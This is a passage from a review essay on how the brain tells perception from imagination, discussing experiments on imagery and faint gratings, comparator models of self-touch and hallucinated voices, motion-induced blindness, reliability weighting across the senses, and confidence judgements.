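The exclusions in the first experiment complicate the comparison between 41% and 25%. Dijkstra and Fleming left out 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt, because their answers were hard to interpret. In the perpendicular condition, some of these people may have mistaken their imagined grating for a real one, which is the confusion under study. But in the matching condition, anyone who made this mistake counted as correctly reporting the real grating.

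Part of the difference could therefore arise without any mixing. Suppose people keep the two signals separate but answer "real" whenever either is strong enough. The perpendicular condition suggests that the real grating alone is strong enough about 25% of the time. The second experiment recruited people until 40 usable participants had reported a grating that was not there. Those 40 were about 12% of the final sample, so imagination alone is strong enough about that often. If the two are independent, at least one will be strong enough about 34% of the time. The observed 41% is higher, but with 146 people in the matching condition, the gap could be due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence against discounting, but weaker evidence that people add the signals together.

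### Why the threshold usually works

If perception and imagination mix, people should confuse them all the time unless one is normally much stronger. Dijkstra and Fleming argue that imagery is weaker because it runs the visual system backwards. Without input from the eyes, excitatory cells in the middle layer of the primary visual cortex stay inactive. Imagery also starts in higher areas whose cells respond to large parts of the visual field, so the signals they send back are less precise. A monitor can therefore distinguish perception from imagery correctly in most cases by using a threshold above the usual strength of imagery, even though it has no information about the source of the signal.

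The best threshold depends on how likely a real stimulus is. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that this may explain Perky's result. Video presentations were rare in 1910, so a person who seemed to see an object on a bare wall had little reason to suspect anything but imagination. Their own participants also changed their minds when they learned more. After the critical trial, participants practised telling left-tilted gratings from right-tilted ones at the same visibility, then answered the question about the critical trial again. In the first experiment, 55% changed their answer, three quarters of them from "imagined" to "real".

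The experience itself may not have changed, since the critical trial was over by then. Dijkstra and Fleming raise a related possibility about Perky's participants, who may have experienced the images as real but concluded that they must be imaginary because they could think of no other explanation. The participant's comment quoted earlier fits this reading. Their experience would then resemble the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists even in people who know the lines are equal. PRM concerns what first inclines people to believe that something is real, whereas participants asked whether something was real give a considered answer, which may also reflect background knowledge.

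### Very vivid imagery and very faint stimuli

A strength threshold should fail when imagery is vivid enough to pass it with no stimulus present, or when a real stimulus is too faint to reach it.

The second experiment supports the prediction about vivid imagery. People who wrongly reported a grating had rated their imagery 2.78 on average in the earlier trials, compared with 2.24 for everyone else (p = .0008). These ratings came before the critical trial, so a mistaken belief about that trial cannot explain them. However, people's scores on a standard questionnaire about how vividly they imagine things in general did not predict their judgements of reality.

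The first experiment fits less well. If vivid imagery adds to a real grating of the same tilt, people with vivid imagery should have been more likely to judge the grating real, but those who judged it imagined had given higher ratings on the earlier trials (2.48 against 2.11, p = .043). Dijkstra and Fleming take both experiments as evidence that vivid imagery makes people worse at telling imagination from reality, perhaps because they find it harder to choose a threshold that separates the two. This is plausible, but it departs from the model they simulated, in which everyone has the same threshold and stronger imagery always makes "real" more likely. A higher threshold in people with vivid imagery would explain why they missed real gratings, but it would also have protected them from false alarms in the second experiment. The difference in the first experiment is only just significant, so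 it may not be worth explaining until someone replicates it.

The simulated threshold also seems too low. Dijkstra and Fleming set it at 2.5, the average strength of imagery in the model. With nothing on the screen, the mixed signal would then exceed the threshold about half the time, but only about 12% of participants in the second experiment reported a grating. A higher threshold would reduce the mismatch without changing the direction of the model's predictions, which the experiments tested.

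Most participants judged a faint real grating to be imaginary, including 59% of those who were imagining the same tilt. They could see such gratings well enough when they were not imagining anything; their performance in the practice task implied an average detection sensitivity of 2.1. In Dijkstra and Fleming's first attempt at the experiment, which used fainter gratings (4% visibility instead of 7%), only 12% of people answered "real", and barely more than half of those named the correct tilt.

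These numbers are what a threshold predicts, but the wording of the question makes them hard to interpret. People would answer that there was only noise on the screen whether they noticed no grating or noticed one but thought they had imagined it. The near-chance accuracy at 4% visibility suggests that many people had not detected the grating at all. To show that people mistake faint perception for imagination, an experiment would need to separate these two cases, for example by asking people what they experienced before asking where it came from.

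Under the same model, hallucinations could arise either because activity in sensory areas becomes strong enough to pass a normal threshold or because the threshold is too low. Some studies have found more vivid imagery in people who hallucinate, but Dijkstra and Fleming also cite conflicting evidence.

### A signal in the fusiform gyrus

If people judge reality by the strength of a mixed signal, some part of the brain should carry that signal whether it comes from the eyes or from imagination. Dijkstra and Fleming looked for it in existing brain scans of 35 people, who had rated either how vividly they imagined something or how clearly they saw it. Both ratings were related to activity in the same three areas towards the front of the brain, including part of the right prefrontal cortex. A computer program trained to tell vivid from faint imagery using activity in these areas could also tell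 clear from unclear perception, and vice versa. It was right only 52 to 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the similarity is real but slight. Overall activity in the early visual cortex was not related to either rating.

In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (*Neuron*, 2025), Dijkstra and a larger group scanned people while they decided whether something was real, which the task in the earlier scans never required. Participants looked for a pattern while imagining one, and the two could match or differ. Scientific American reports that when they matched, people were more likely to say they saw the pattern even if it was not there. People also described their imagery as more vivid when a matching pattern was present.

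The effect on vividness helps answer the question that the 2023 experiments left open, which is whether people mix the two signals or keep them separate and answer "real" when either is strong. A pattern on the screen should make imagery seem more vivid only if the signals mix. However, people may have rated the pattern they saw instead of the one they imagined. The second experiment of 2023 does not settle this, because nothing was on the screen.

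The scans linked judgements of reality to the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain that is active both when people see things and when they imagine them. The stronger the total activity there, whatever its source, the more likely people were to judge that the pattern was real. Trial-to-trial variations in this activity also predicted when people would confuse imagination with perception. This region interacted with a network of frontal areas whose activity reflected the final yes-or-no judgement.

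This arrangement looks like the one PRM needs, with a graded signal in a sensory area and a classification further forward. Nakamura and Lau (2025) draw a similar conclusion in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describing the fusiform signals as ones "that are monitored by higher brain regions". The scans show that the areas interact, but they cannot show that the frontal areas classify the fusiform activity in the sense PRM requires. The frontal areas might just be preparing the answer the experiment asks for. Attention could also increase fusiform activity and make people readier to say "real" without either effect causing the other. A stronger test would be to stimulate the fusiform gyrus while people imagine something and see whether they more often take what they imagine for real.

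### Is strength the only cue?

The recordings of Wadia and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the idea that only the strength of activity separates perception from imagination. They come from the same part of the brain, but the average responses to seen and imagined objects were comparable. Wadia said in WGCU's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) that the cells that reactivated did so "with roughly equal strength". Yet the researchers could easily tell from the recordings whether a patient was seeing or imagining an object. Some cells were active only during perception and others only during imagination, so the difference may lie in which cells are active as well as in how active they are.

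The conflict may be less serious than it looks. The recordings cover 107 cells in six patients, while brain scans measure the combined activity of far more. The patients also imagined the objects with their eyes closed, and were not asked to judge whether the objects were real. As Fleming pointed out in his example of two people in a dark room, closed eyelids are good evidence that visual activity does not come from outside, so the patients had no need to compare strengths. Even if researchers can find a difference in the recordings, the brain may not use it.

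*A transformation from vision to imagery in the human brain* (2025) gives further evidence that imagery is more than a weak copy of perception. It compared activity in the early visual cortex during the two. Activity during perception varies along many dimensions, meaning that different images produce many independent patterns. Activity during imagery varied along about half as many dimensions, and these were rotated relative to those of perception, so they could account for only 25 to 50% of the variation in perceptual activity. A monitor sensitive to these patterns could distinguish a vivid image from a faint stimulus that produces equally strong activity, which a strength threshold cannot do.

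Top-down control may also help the brain tell perception from imagination. The 2023 results count against a mechanism that subtracts whatever a person intends to imagine, but a monitor could still use a lack of control as evidence that something is real. In a description of her research project on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, Dijkstra hypothesizes that the brain judges something to be real when the sensory signal is strong and cognitive control is low. The influence of control would be hard to see in an experiment where everyone tries equally hard to imagine a grating, because the amount of control varies little.

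Control matters more when people move. Dijkstra and Fleming note that eye movements and speech produce sensory signals about as strong as those from outside events. A strength threshold would class them all as real, so the brain needs another way to tell which ones it caused, such as predicting the consequences of its own actions.

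## Telling self-caused from world-caused activity

Activity can be both self-caused and world-caused. When someone reads a sentence aloud, for example, the activity in their auditory cortex is caused by a real sound that they made. The two can seem like opposites because "self-generated" has at least three meanings. It can describe activity that originates inside the nervous system without a current stimulus, activity that results from a person's own action on the world, as when speakers hear their own words, or activity that the person intended.

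| Activity | Originates inside | Results from own action on the world | Intended | Shows something that is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous firing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Intrusive image | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deliberate image | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| One's own voice | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Someone else's voice | No | No | No | Yes |

In these five cases, activity shows something that is there if and only if it originates outside. Sorting the cases by action or by intention would divide them differently. But the best-studied mechanism for recognising self-generated activity detects the results of action.

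### The comparator model

When someone touches their own arm, the motor system sends a command to the muscles and a copy of the movement plan to a forward model, which predicts what the movement will feel like. The brain then compares this prediction with the actual sensation. According to *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch*, this comparator model is the standard explanation of why self-touch feels weak: the brain attenuates sensations that match the prediction.

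Physiologists call the copy of the motor command an efference copy. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) explains that many researchers prefer the broader term "corollary discharge", because the signal need not be an exact copy and can leave the motor system at several stages. The paper also connects the signal with the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions.

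In its simplest form, the comparison is a subtraction:

remainder = actual input − predicted input

The brain subtracts the activity its forward model predicts from the total and attributes the remainder to the world. Suppose a person talks while a radio is playing, and the voice contributes 7 units of auditory activity and the radio 3. If the forward model predicts 7, the remainder is 3, which is the radio's share. If it predicts only 2, the remainder is 8, and the person attributes 5 units of their own voice to an outside source.

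Eye movements show that the comparison need not remove an object from experience. When the eyes turn right, a stationary dot ends up further left in the visual field, because its image has shifted across the retina. The brain can use the command to the eye muscles to predict this shift and attribute it to the eyes instead of the dot. The person still sees the dot and is right to believe it is there, even though the shift is self-caused.

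A corollary discharge can be very simple. Whitford and Ford describe a single nerve cell in the cricket that suppresses the auditory neurons while the cricket chirps, which keeps them from fatiguing. This cell doesn't need to represent any other state as real or unreal, so evidence of corollary discharge is not by itself evidence of a higher-order monitor.

The comparator treats unpredicted input as external, but Dijkstra and colleagues also consider the reverse rule, that unpredicted input is more likely to be internal. If a polar bear appeared in someone's living room, they might well doubt that it was real. The two rules use different predictions. A doorbell is unpredicted in the comparator's sense because the listener's own commands didn't cause it, but unlike the polar bear, it fits what people know about houses. A monitor that used predictability as a cue would have to distinguish these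 two kinds of surprise.

### Self-produced touch

*Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999) reports the classic experiment on self-produced touch. A robot touched participants' right palms, either on its own or when they moved the arm of another robot with their left hand. Participants consistently rated the same touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant when they produced it themselves.

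The second robot could also delay the touch. As the delay increased from zero to 200 milliseconds, people found the touch increasingly ticklish, although the left hand made the same movement and the right hand felt the same stimulus. The comparator model predicts this result because a late touch no longer matches the sensation predicted from the movement. The result is hard to explain if moving one hand simply dulls sensation in the other.

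Predicting a touch is not enough to weaken it. Knoetsch and Zimmermann (2021), in *The spatial specificity of sensory attenuation for self-touch*, point out that a touch from someone else still tickles when people know it is coming. They also found that attenuation is specific enough to differ between neighbouring fingers. *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* describes an earlier experiment by Weiskrantz and colleagues, in which the person's hand sometimes moved passively with the tickling device. This passive self-tickling tickled more than active self-tickling but less than being tickled by another person. So feeling one's hand move seems to reduce the tickle, and commanding the movement reduces it further.

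However, *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports a result that the model does not predict. People found another person's touch less ticklish when they were tickling themselves at the same time. They could not have predicted that touch from their own motor commands, so a precise comparator should not have suppressed it. The study proposes a more general inhibition during self-touch. Such inhibition may well exist, but explaining the effects of delay and location would also require a more precise process.

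Even where the model succeeds, it explains why a touch feels weaker but not why anyone would judge it unreal. People who stroke their own palm don't doubt that something is touching it.

### Hallucinated voices

Research on schizophrenia connects the comparator model more directly with reality monitoring. Around 60–80% of people with schizophrenia and related disorders hear voices when nobody is speaking, according to *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations*. Many researchers suspect that the voice is the person's own inner speech, the silent talking most people do in their heads. If the brain fails to predict inner speech, it may attribute the speech to someone else, as in the radio example. Whitford and Ford trace the general idea to Feinberg, who suggested in 1978 that a failure of corollary discharge may underlie the confusion between self and world in schizophrenia.

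Much of the evidence comes from studies of people speaking aloud. Participants repeat a syllable such as "ah" while electrodes record their brain activity, then listen to a recording of themselves. The auditory cortex normally responds less during speech than during listening. Whitford and Ford count more than a dozen studies in which this reduction was smaller in people with schizophrenia or at high risk of it. But these studies involve audible speech, whereas the theory of hallucinated voices concerns inner speech.

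Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, tested inner speech directly in 55 patients who currently heard voices, 44 patients with similar diagnoses who did not, and 43 healthy people. Participants said "ba" or "bi" in their heads at the exact moment one of these syllables played through their headphones. In a passive condition, they only listened. The researchers measured the N1, a brain response that peaks about a tenth of a second after a sound begins.

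In healthy people, the N1 was smaller when the inner syllable matched the audible one than when it didn't match or there was no inner syllable. In patients who heard voices, a match made the N1 larger. This supports a link between hallucinated voices and the brain's handling of inner speech. *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression* found no evidence that expectation without inner speech produces the reduction seen in healthy people, which counts against the idea that inner speech merely makes people expect the matching sound.

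A missing prediction does not fully explain these results, though, because it would make the response to a match equal to the response to passive listening, not larger. The researchers had also expected patients without current voices to resemble healthy people, but these patients had a smaller N1 when the syllables did not match. Of these 44 patients, 28 had heard voices in the past, so the abnormality may reflect a lasting tendency or the illness in general. The patients who currently heard voices were also taking higher doses of antipsychotic medication. The N1 in this experiment was always a response to a real sound, so it shows how inner speech affects hearing but not how a silent thought comes to seem like a voice.

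Another difficulty is that a lack of control doesn't usually make an experience seem external. Dijkstra and colleagues mention that images during mind-wandering and the intrusive images of post-traumatic stress disorder come automatically, yet people still recognise them as internal. A failed prediction would therefore have to combine with something else, perhaps unusually strong sensory activity, to produce a hallucination.

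It is also uncertain how far the model extends to visual imagination. Participants in the syllable experiment imagined moving their mouths, which plausibly involves a motor command. Picturing a grating involves no obvious motor command, and Dijkstra and Fleming found no sign that people discount the gratings they intend to imagine.

### What counts as world-caused

Activity counts as world-caused only if it comes from the thing it represents, so an external cause is not enough. For example, a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex from a coil outside the head can make a person see a brief flash, called a phosphene. The activity represents a flash of light, but there was none, so a monitor that accepted the phosphene as real would be wrong.

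A comparator would lead the brain to wrongly attribute the phosphene to the world, because no command predicts it and the whole signal would remain after the subtraction. If the person pressed the button that triggered the pulse, they might learn to predict the flash, but this would not make it any more or less real. Dijkstra and colleagues classify phosphenes as experiences that seem internal although the person believes they have an external source. That belief is correct in that the pulse came from outside, but there was no external light. If phosphenes do seem internal, something other than a comparator must make them seem that way.

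Retinal implants raise a question about the requirement that the thing represented produce the activity "in the normal way". *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters* describes a chip under the retina that turns light into electrical stimulation. The chip produces brain activity by an unusual route, but that activity still depends on the shape of the letter in front of the patient, and patients can read the letter. It would be odd to deny that they perceive it. The activity needs to depend systematically on what it represents, as it does with the chip but not with the magnetic coil.

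In the same study, directly stimulating fixed points on the retina, without light, produced percepts that faded. They faded after about 15 seconds when pulses came about every three seconds, and after about half a second at ten pulses a second. With the light-sensitive chip, patients could see an image continuously. The study attributes the difference to small involuntary eye movements, which keep shifting the image across the chip.

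### Stabilised images and motion-induced blindness

Real light can fade from view in the same way. Researchers can stabilise an image on the retina with a contact lens that carries a tiny projector, so that the image moves with the eye. In most cases the image soon disappears, although its light still reaches the retina. Michel attributes this to the reality monitor, which he says discards signals that follow eye movements because objects in the world do not usually do so.

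Some signals that move with the eyes come from the eyes. The blood vessels of the retina cast shadows on the light-sensitive cells behind them, but people do not normally see these shadows. They can become visible when light enters from the side, through the white of the eye, as *How we perceive our own retina* describes. A scotoma, a blind area that usually results from damage to the retina, also moves with the eye. A visual system that ignored such signals would avoid mistaking its own defects for objects.

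New and Scholl used this idea to explain motion-induced blindness in *Perceptual scotomas* (2008). In a typical display, a bright yellow dot stays still while a grid of blue crosses rotates around it. People who keep their eyes fixed on one point see the dot vanish and return repeatedly, although it never leaves the screen. New and Scholl propose that when a small object stays the same while everything around it changes, the visual system treats it as a scotoma and removes it from awareness. Dots also vanish more readily when they drift downwards than when they drift upwards, which may reflect the way floaters sink in the fluid of the eye.

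The main rival explanation for why stabilised images fade is adaptation, in which cells respond less and less to an unchanging stimulus. This explanation requires no judgement about what is real. The implant study suggests that cells in the inner retina undergo prolonged inhibition when electrodes stimulate them repeatedly. Michel cites a review by Rozhkova and Nikolaev, who conclude that adaptation cannot explain all the findings and posit an additional "interpretation mechanism". Even if they are right, adaptation may account for much of the effect that Michel treats as a prediction of PRM.

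Adaptation is a less complete explanation of motion-induced blindness. *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* notes that the effect persists when the target moves or flickers, although movement should keep stimulating fresh cells and flicker should refresh the same ones. *Motion-Induced Blindness and Troxler Fading* (Bonneh, Donner and colleagues, 2014) compared the effect with the fading of faint objects in peripheral vision, which researchers usually attribute to adaptation. Ten observers reported when a spot of varying contrast disappeared, with and without a moving pattern around it. When the pattern was absent, raising the spot's contrast halved the rate of disappearances, but when it was present, raising the contrast doubled the rate.

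Bonneh and colleagues infer that motion-induced blindness combines adaptation with competition between the cells that respond to the spot and those that respond to the pattern. Something similar may happen when each eye sees a different picture and perception alternates between them. Their account and New and Scholl's could both be true, because competition could be how the visual system discards apparent defects. But competition could also serve no such purpose. Stronger spots also stayed invisible for less time overall, which could be because a bright spot is less like a defect or because it competes better.

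Two further findings bear on whether a reality monitor makes the targets disappear. Bonneh and colleagues cite evidence that targets can still produce afterimages while they are invisible, so at least some first-order processing continues. That fits Michel's view that the monitor withholds awareness from an intact representation. But Dieter, Tadin and Pearson (2015), in *Motion-induced blindness continues outside visual awareness and without attention*, used flashing images to keep the entire display out of awareness, and when the display became visible again, the yellow target was sometimes missing. The process that removes the target can therefore operate while people are unaware of the whole display. A reality monitor might still classify suppressed signals, but an earlier stage of vision could remove the target without one.

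If Michel is right, these cases add another kind of signal to the monitor's contrast class. He divides internally generated signals into noise and top-down activity, but the shadow of a blood vessel is neither, because outside light produces it and it depends systematically on a real vessel. The monitor would be wrong to treat the shadow as an object in front of the eye. In motion-induced blindness it makes the opposite error and discards a dot that really is there.

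### What a comparator can contribute

A monitor that treated everything self-caused as unreal would reject a person's own voice, their footsteps and the feel of their hand on their arm, all of which are real. It would also accept anything that no command had predicted, including random firing, phosphenes and intrusive images. Moving the criterion would not fix these errors, because the comparator measures whether the person's action caused the input, and input can be real or unreal whether or not the person caused it.

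A comparator can still help a reality monitor if a match with the prediction does not count as evidence that the perception is unreal. When the eyes move and the image of a dot shifts across the retina as predicted, the dot is probably in the world. If the image stays in the same place on the retina, its source is more likely to be in the eye. When someone speaks and hears the sound they predicted, the match is evidence that they really spoke aloud. In both cases the brain can recognise its own contribution and still accept the perception as true.

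But the evidence from eye movements has limits. Dijkstra and colleagues cite findings that the brain also re-maps internally generated representations when the eyes move, much as it does perceived objects. An imagined dot could therefore appear to pass the test, unless the monitor had direct access to activity on the retina.

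## Telling reliable from degraded input

When someone sees a red dot through thick fog, the dot causes the activity in their visual system. A monitor that checked only for random firing, imagination and self-caused signals would accept this activity. But the activity indicates the dot's position and size less reliably than it would in clear air. On one of Michel's descriptions, the monitor's task is to assess the reliability of sensory signals, so it tracks this difference.

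### Reliability and source

Reliability is the degree to which a signal accurately indicates the feature it represents, whatever the signal's source. If a person judges the position of the same dot many times, the estimates will scatter, and fog will make them scatter more. Researchers often measure reliability as the inverse of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 2 millimetres therefore reduces the reliability from 1 to 0.25.

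A clear view and a view through fog have the same source but differ in reliability. Internally generated activity varies in a similar way. A faintly imagined dot may have only a vague position, whereas a hallucinated dot may be sharp and have a definite position.

*Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026) reviews Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost some of their vision see figures, animals or patterns that are not there. These hallucinations usually look clear and well defined, although the patients see their real surroundings poorly. A monitor that ranked activity by sharpness alone would therefore rate the hallucinations above the real surroundings. Most patients nevertheless know that the hallucinations are not real. Up to 60% are confused at first, particularly when a hallucination suits its surroundings, so patients may rely more on plausibility than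 on image quality to judge what is real.

A sharp hallucination is reliable only in the sense that its position may vary little from moment to moment. It indicates nothing about the world, like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. A better example of reliable internal activity is someone picturing their kitchen to find the light switch in the dark. The image comes from memory, but it may indicate where the switch is more accurately than a glimpse in near-darkness would.

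Michel writes that the monitor's output includes information about how reliably a signal represents the world as it is now. If reliability takes the signal's source into account, every hallucination is unreliable, however sharp, and "reliable" means little more than "reflecting the world". If reliability covers only the kind of accuracy that fog reduces, grading it is an additional task beyond telling whether a signal reflects the world.

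### Combining the senses

The brain does seem to take this kind of accuracy into account when it combines the senses. Suppose someone looks at a mug while holding it, and vision puts its width at 80 millimetres and touch at 85. If both estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and follow bell-shaped curves, the unbiased combination with the least variance is a weighted average:

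combined estimate = w_V × visual estimate + w_T × touch estimate

w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²)

w_T = 1 − w_V

Here σ_V and σ_T are the standard deviations of vision and touch, so the weight of each sense is proportional to its inverse variance. If the standard deviations are 1 for vision and 2 for touch, the inverse variances are 1 and 0.25, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 81 millimetres. If fog on the person's glasses raises the standard deviation of vision to 4, its inverse variance falls to 0.0625, the weights reverse to 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined estimate becomes 84 millimetres.

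The rule still uses the foggy view. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.8, slightly lower than the 2 for touch alone.

*Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* cites several experiments in which people combined sight and touch much as this rule prescribes. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* extends the finding to two cues within touch, one from the skin and the other from the position of the limbs and fingers.

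Weighting signals by inverse variance corrects for scatter but not for constant errors. *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* describes an experiment by Rock and Victor in which people grasped an object while a lens distorted its visible size, and their judgements followed vision. A lens can make visual estimates wrong without making them scatter more, so a system using this rule would still rely on them. When Heller instead blurred people's view with stained glass, vision contributed less.

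The combination can also include imagined signals. Berger and Ehrsson (2017), in *The Content of Imagined Sounds Changes Visual Motion Perception*, showed 24 people two discs that met and moved apart, a display in which the discs can seem either to cross or to bounce. People reported more bounces when they imagined a collision-like sound at the moment the discs met, but not when they imagined the same sound played backwards. Real sounds had the same effects in another group. The imagined sound influenced people's reports even though they knew they were imagining it, and more so in those who imagined it vividly. This suggests that the brain can combine signals without first excluding the imagined ones, but the experiment did not measure the variance of the signals, so it does not test the weighting rule.

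Weighting by reliability doesn't require a higher-order monitor either. Suppose some visual cells and some touch cells each respond most to a particular width. A clear view produces a narrow peak of activity across the visual cells, and fog produces a broad one. If a circuit multiplies the visual activity for each width by the touch activity for the same width, the resulting peak will lie closer to the narrower of the two. If the original peaks are bell-shaped and suitably narrow or broad, the resulting peak lies at exactly the width the formula gives. The circuit therefore weights each sense by its reliability without representing either sense as reliable.

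### The fog objection

PRM needs the monitor to do more than weight signals, because the monitor's classification is supposed to determine which states are conscious. Michel's robot forms no perceptual beliefs from signals that its monitor classifies as unreliable. If the human monitor also keeps such signals out of consciousness, the theory faces an objection:

1. If the monitor keeps unreliable signals out of consciousness, people do not consciously see a scene when their visual signals about it are unreliable.
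2. In fog, people's visual signals about a scene are unreliable.
3. So if the monitor keeps unreliable signals out of consciousness, people do not consciously see foggy scenes.
4. People do consciously see foggy scenes, although the scenes look blurred.
5. So the monitor does not keep unreliable signals out of consciousness, and grading reliability is not what separates conscious from unconscious states.

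A defender of PRM can reject the second premise by pointing out that a signal can be unreliable about one feature and reliable about another. Suppose someone with fogged glasses has to tell apart two mugs whose widths differ by 2 millimetres. If their estimates of width have a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, they will be right only about 60% of the time, compared with 84% if it is 1 millimetre. But they will almost never confuse a mug with a bucket 200 millimetres wider. On this reply, people see a blurred scene because their signals about its coarse features are reliable, and they miss its details for lack of reliable signals about them.

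This reply fits many cases of blurred vision. *Lessons from Blur* (Martina, 2023) compares a short-sighted person, Shorty, with a normally sighted person looking at the same eye chart. A large letter T looks blurry to Shorty, but he may still reliably recognise it as a T. Letters further down may look so blurry that he can't tell them apart, though he could presumably still tell that there are small dark marks in a row. On this reply, he will experience the marks but not definite letter shapes, which seems right.

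The view that reliability only determines which features enter consciousness has more trouble with small changes in blur. Martina points out that the T could become slightly blurrier while Shorty still perceives its shape. On this view, if the same features enter his consciousness before and after the change, his experience should stay the same. A defender could say that the T's edges now have a less definite position in his experience, so the features have changed. Some philosophers explain blur in terms of less determinate locations or shapes. Others, including Vance, treat it as a distinctive way of experiencing things that goes with imprecise visual processing. On Vance's view, imprecision affects how a scene looks even when the person sees the same features.

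The reply may also be impossible to refute, since a defender can describe almost any blurred experience coarsely enough that the signal counts as reliable. To test it, researchers would need to specify the features and how reliable the signal must be before asking people what they experienced.

Blindsight poses the reverse problem, because patients' signals can be fairly reliable yet apparently not conscious. If the cause is an outdated estimate of noise, as Lau proposed, then consciousness depends on the monitor's estimate of reliability, and actual reliability matters only by affecting that estimate. But this doesn't answer the fog objection, because people in fog often know their vision is poor and still see.

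The objection therefore succeeds against a monitor that excludes every signal it estimates to be unreliable, but not against one that passes signals on with a reliability grade. Michel's account allows for the second kind, since the pointer the monitor sends to the belief system could indicate that a state is only a rough guide to the world. The fog scene would then be conscious, and the grade would affect how firmly the person believed what they saw. But something other than the grade would have to determine whether the monitor sent a pointer at all.

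### Confidence

Morales and Lau, in *Confidence Tracks Consciousness*, define confidence as the subjective probability of being correct in a task. Confidence concerns a particular answer, whereas reliability is a property of a signal. Suppose a mug is equally likely to be 79 or 81 millimetres wide, and vision puts its width at 81. If visual estimates have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the probability that the mug is 81 millimetres wide is 88%. If fogged glasses raise the standard deviation to 4, the probability is only 53%, but a person who hasn't noticed the fog might still be 88% confident. The overconfidence that people show in peripheral vision may come from a similar mistake.

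Because the answer is either right or wrong, researchers can compare confidence with accuracy, which they can't do with a report of how clear an experience was. Morales and Lau consider this a reason to use confidence as an indicator of consciousness, but they warn against equating the two. For example, someone who knows that 70% of the stimuli are of one type could close their eyes and still be fairly confident when naming that type.

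People can also consciously see something at the edge of their vision without being confident about what it is. Morales and Lau reply that such people are usually confident that *something* is there. This supports the reply to the fog objection, because the presence of something is a very coarse feature. Morales and Lau are answering objections from Rosenthal, who argues in *Consciousness and confidence* (2019) that confidence is a less reliable measure of consciousness than people's reports of what they experience.

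Michel suggests that the brain may reuse some of the reality monitor's computations to produce confidence ratings. If so, researchers might be able to use those ratings to infer which signals the monitor can distinguish.

### Confidence when people imagine what they are looking for

Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested whether people become less confident when imagination contributes to what they report seeing. Online participants looked for a faint grating that gradually appeared in flickering noise on half of the trials. While looking, they imagined that grating in some blocks, a perpendicular one in others, and nothing in the rest. After each trial, they said whether a grating had been on the screen and rated their confidence on a slider. After exclusions, 102 people took part in the first experiment and 111 in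 the second, which repeated it with a different procedure for setting the difficulty.

If imagining the target adds to the signal from the screen, it should make people answer "present" more often, as a rise in excitability does. A person with insight into this effect would be less confident when answering "present" and more confident when answering "absent". A person without it would take the added activity as further evidence of a grating, and so would be more confident when answering "present" and less confident when answering "absent".

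Imagining the target made people more willing to answer "present". The standard measure of bias is zero when people favour neither answer and positive when they favour "absent". It fell from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment (p = .0025) and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second (p = .015). Sensitivity did not change significantly.

To measure insight, Dijkstra and colleagues estimated how far above the criterion a signal had to be for a confident "present" response, and how far below it for a confident "absent" response. Insight would make the first distance larger than the second. The estimated difference was −0.07 in the first experiment (95% interval −0.33 to 0.22) and −0.14 in the second (−0.44 to 0.15), so neither experiment found any sign of insight.

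These intervals rule out complete insight but not partial insight. If the two distances are equal without imagery, a person who fully allowed for the shifts in bias would show a difference of about 0.42 in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second. Someone who allowed for half of each shift would show about 0.21 and 0.12, which are just inside the intervals. Conventional tests of average confidence were also inconclusive. In the first experiment, imagining the target had no significant effect. In the second, it made people more confident in their "present" answers, as expected if they lacked insight.

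People did show some insight when asked about the task as a whole. At the end of the second experiment, they rated how imagining the target had affected their tendency to report a grating, from 0 (much less likely) through 50 (no effect) to 100 (much more likely). The average rating was 68. But people who gave higher ratings did not show significantly larger shifts in bias, and the ratings were not significantly related to confidence during the task. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that people may have answered from abstract knowledge instead of from their experience during the trials.

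The wording of the main question also matters, because "Was there a grating on the screen?" could be about what people saw or what they believed. Dijkstra and colleagues cite a study by Mihali and colleagues, who explained a visual illusion to participants and then asked the two questions separately. Participants took the illusion into account when they reported what they believed, but not when they reported what they saw. In each case, their confidence followed the answer they had just given.

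### Do confidence and reality judgements share a mechanism?

The 2024 results are evidence that judgements of reality and confidence use the same input, but they do not show whether the same mechanism makes both. A single mechanism that judged both whether a grating was real and how confident to be would explain the results. Two separate mechanisms would make the same error if both received a signal in which imagination and perception had already mixed, because neither could separate the two contributions. Researchers could test whether the mechanism is shared by stimulating or temporarily disrupting candidate brain areas and seeing whether the two judgements always change together.

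The results are evidence against a monitor that labels each signal as imagined or real and lets confidence judgments use the label. If participants had such labels, they should have been less confident when imagination had produced or strengthened the signal. But the gratings were faint, so such labels might still exist for stronger signals.

Confidence in these experiments still distinguished correct from incorrect answers about as well when people imagined the target as when they imagined nothing. In the second experiment, imagining a perpendicular grating reduced sensitivity from 1.72 to 1.56, and average confidence fell slightly, from 53.5 to 52.1. Dijkstra and colleagues think the drop in confidence probably reflects the drop in performance. If so, people registered that their perception had worsened, even though they did not register that imagination was adding to it when they pictured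 the target.

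## Whether these are one discrimination or several

A reality monitor may do one job or several, depending on whether we count the questions it answers, the computations it performs or the mechanisms that perform them. For example, a shop's checks on banknotes may all be for deciding whether a note is genuine. Measuring a note and looking for a watermark can still require different computations, and the shop could use one machine for both or a separate machine for each.

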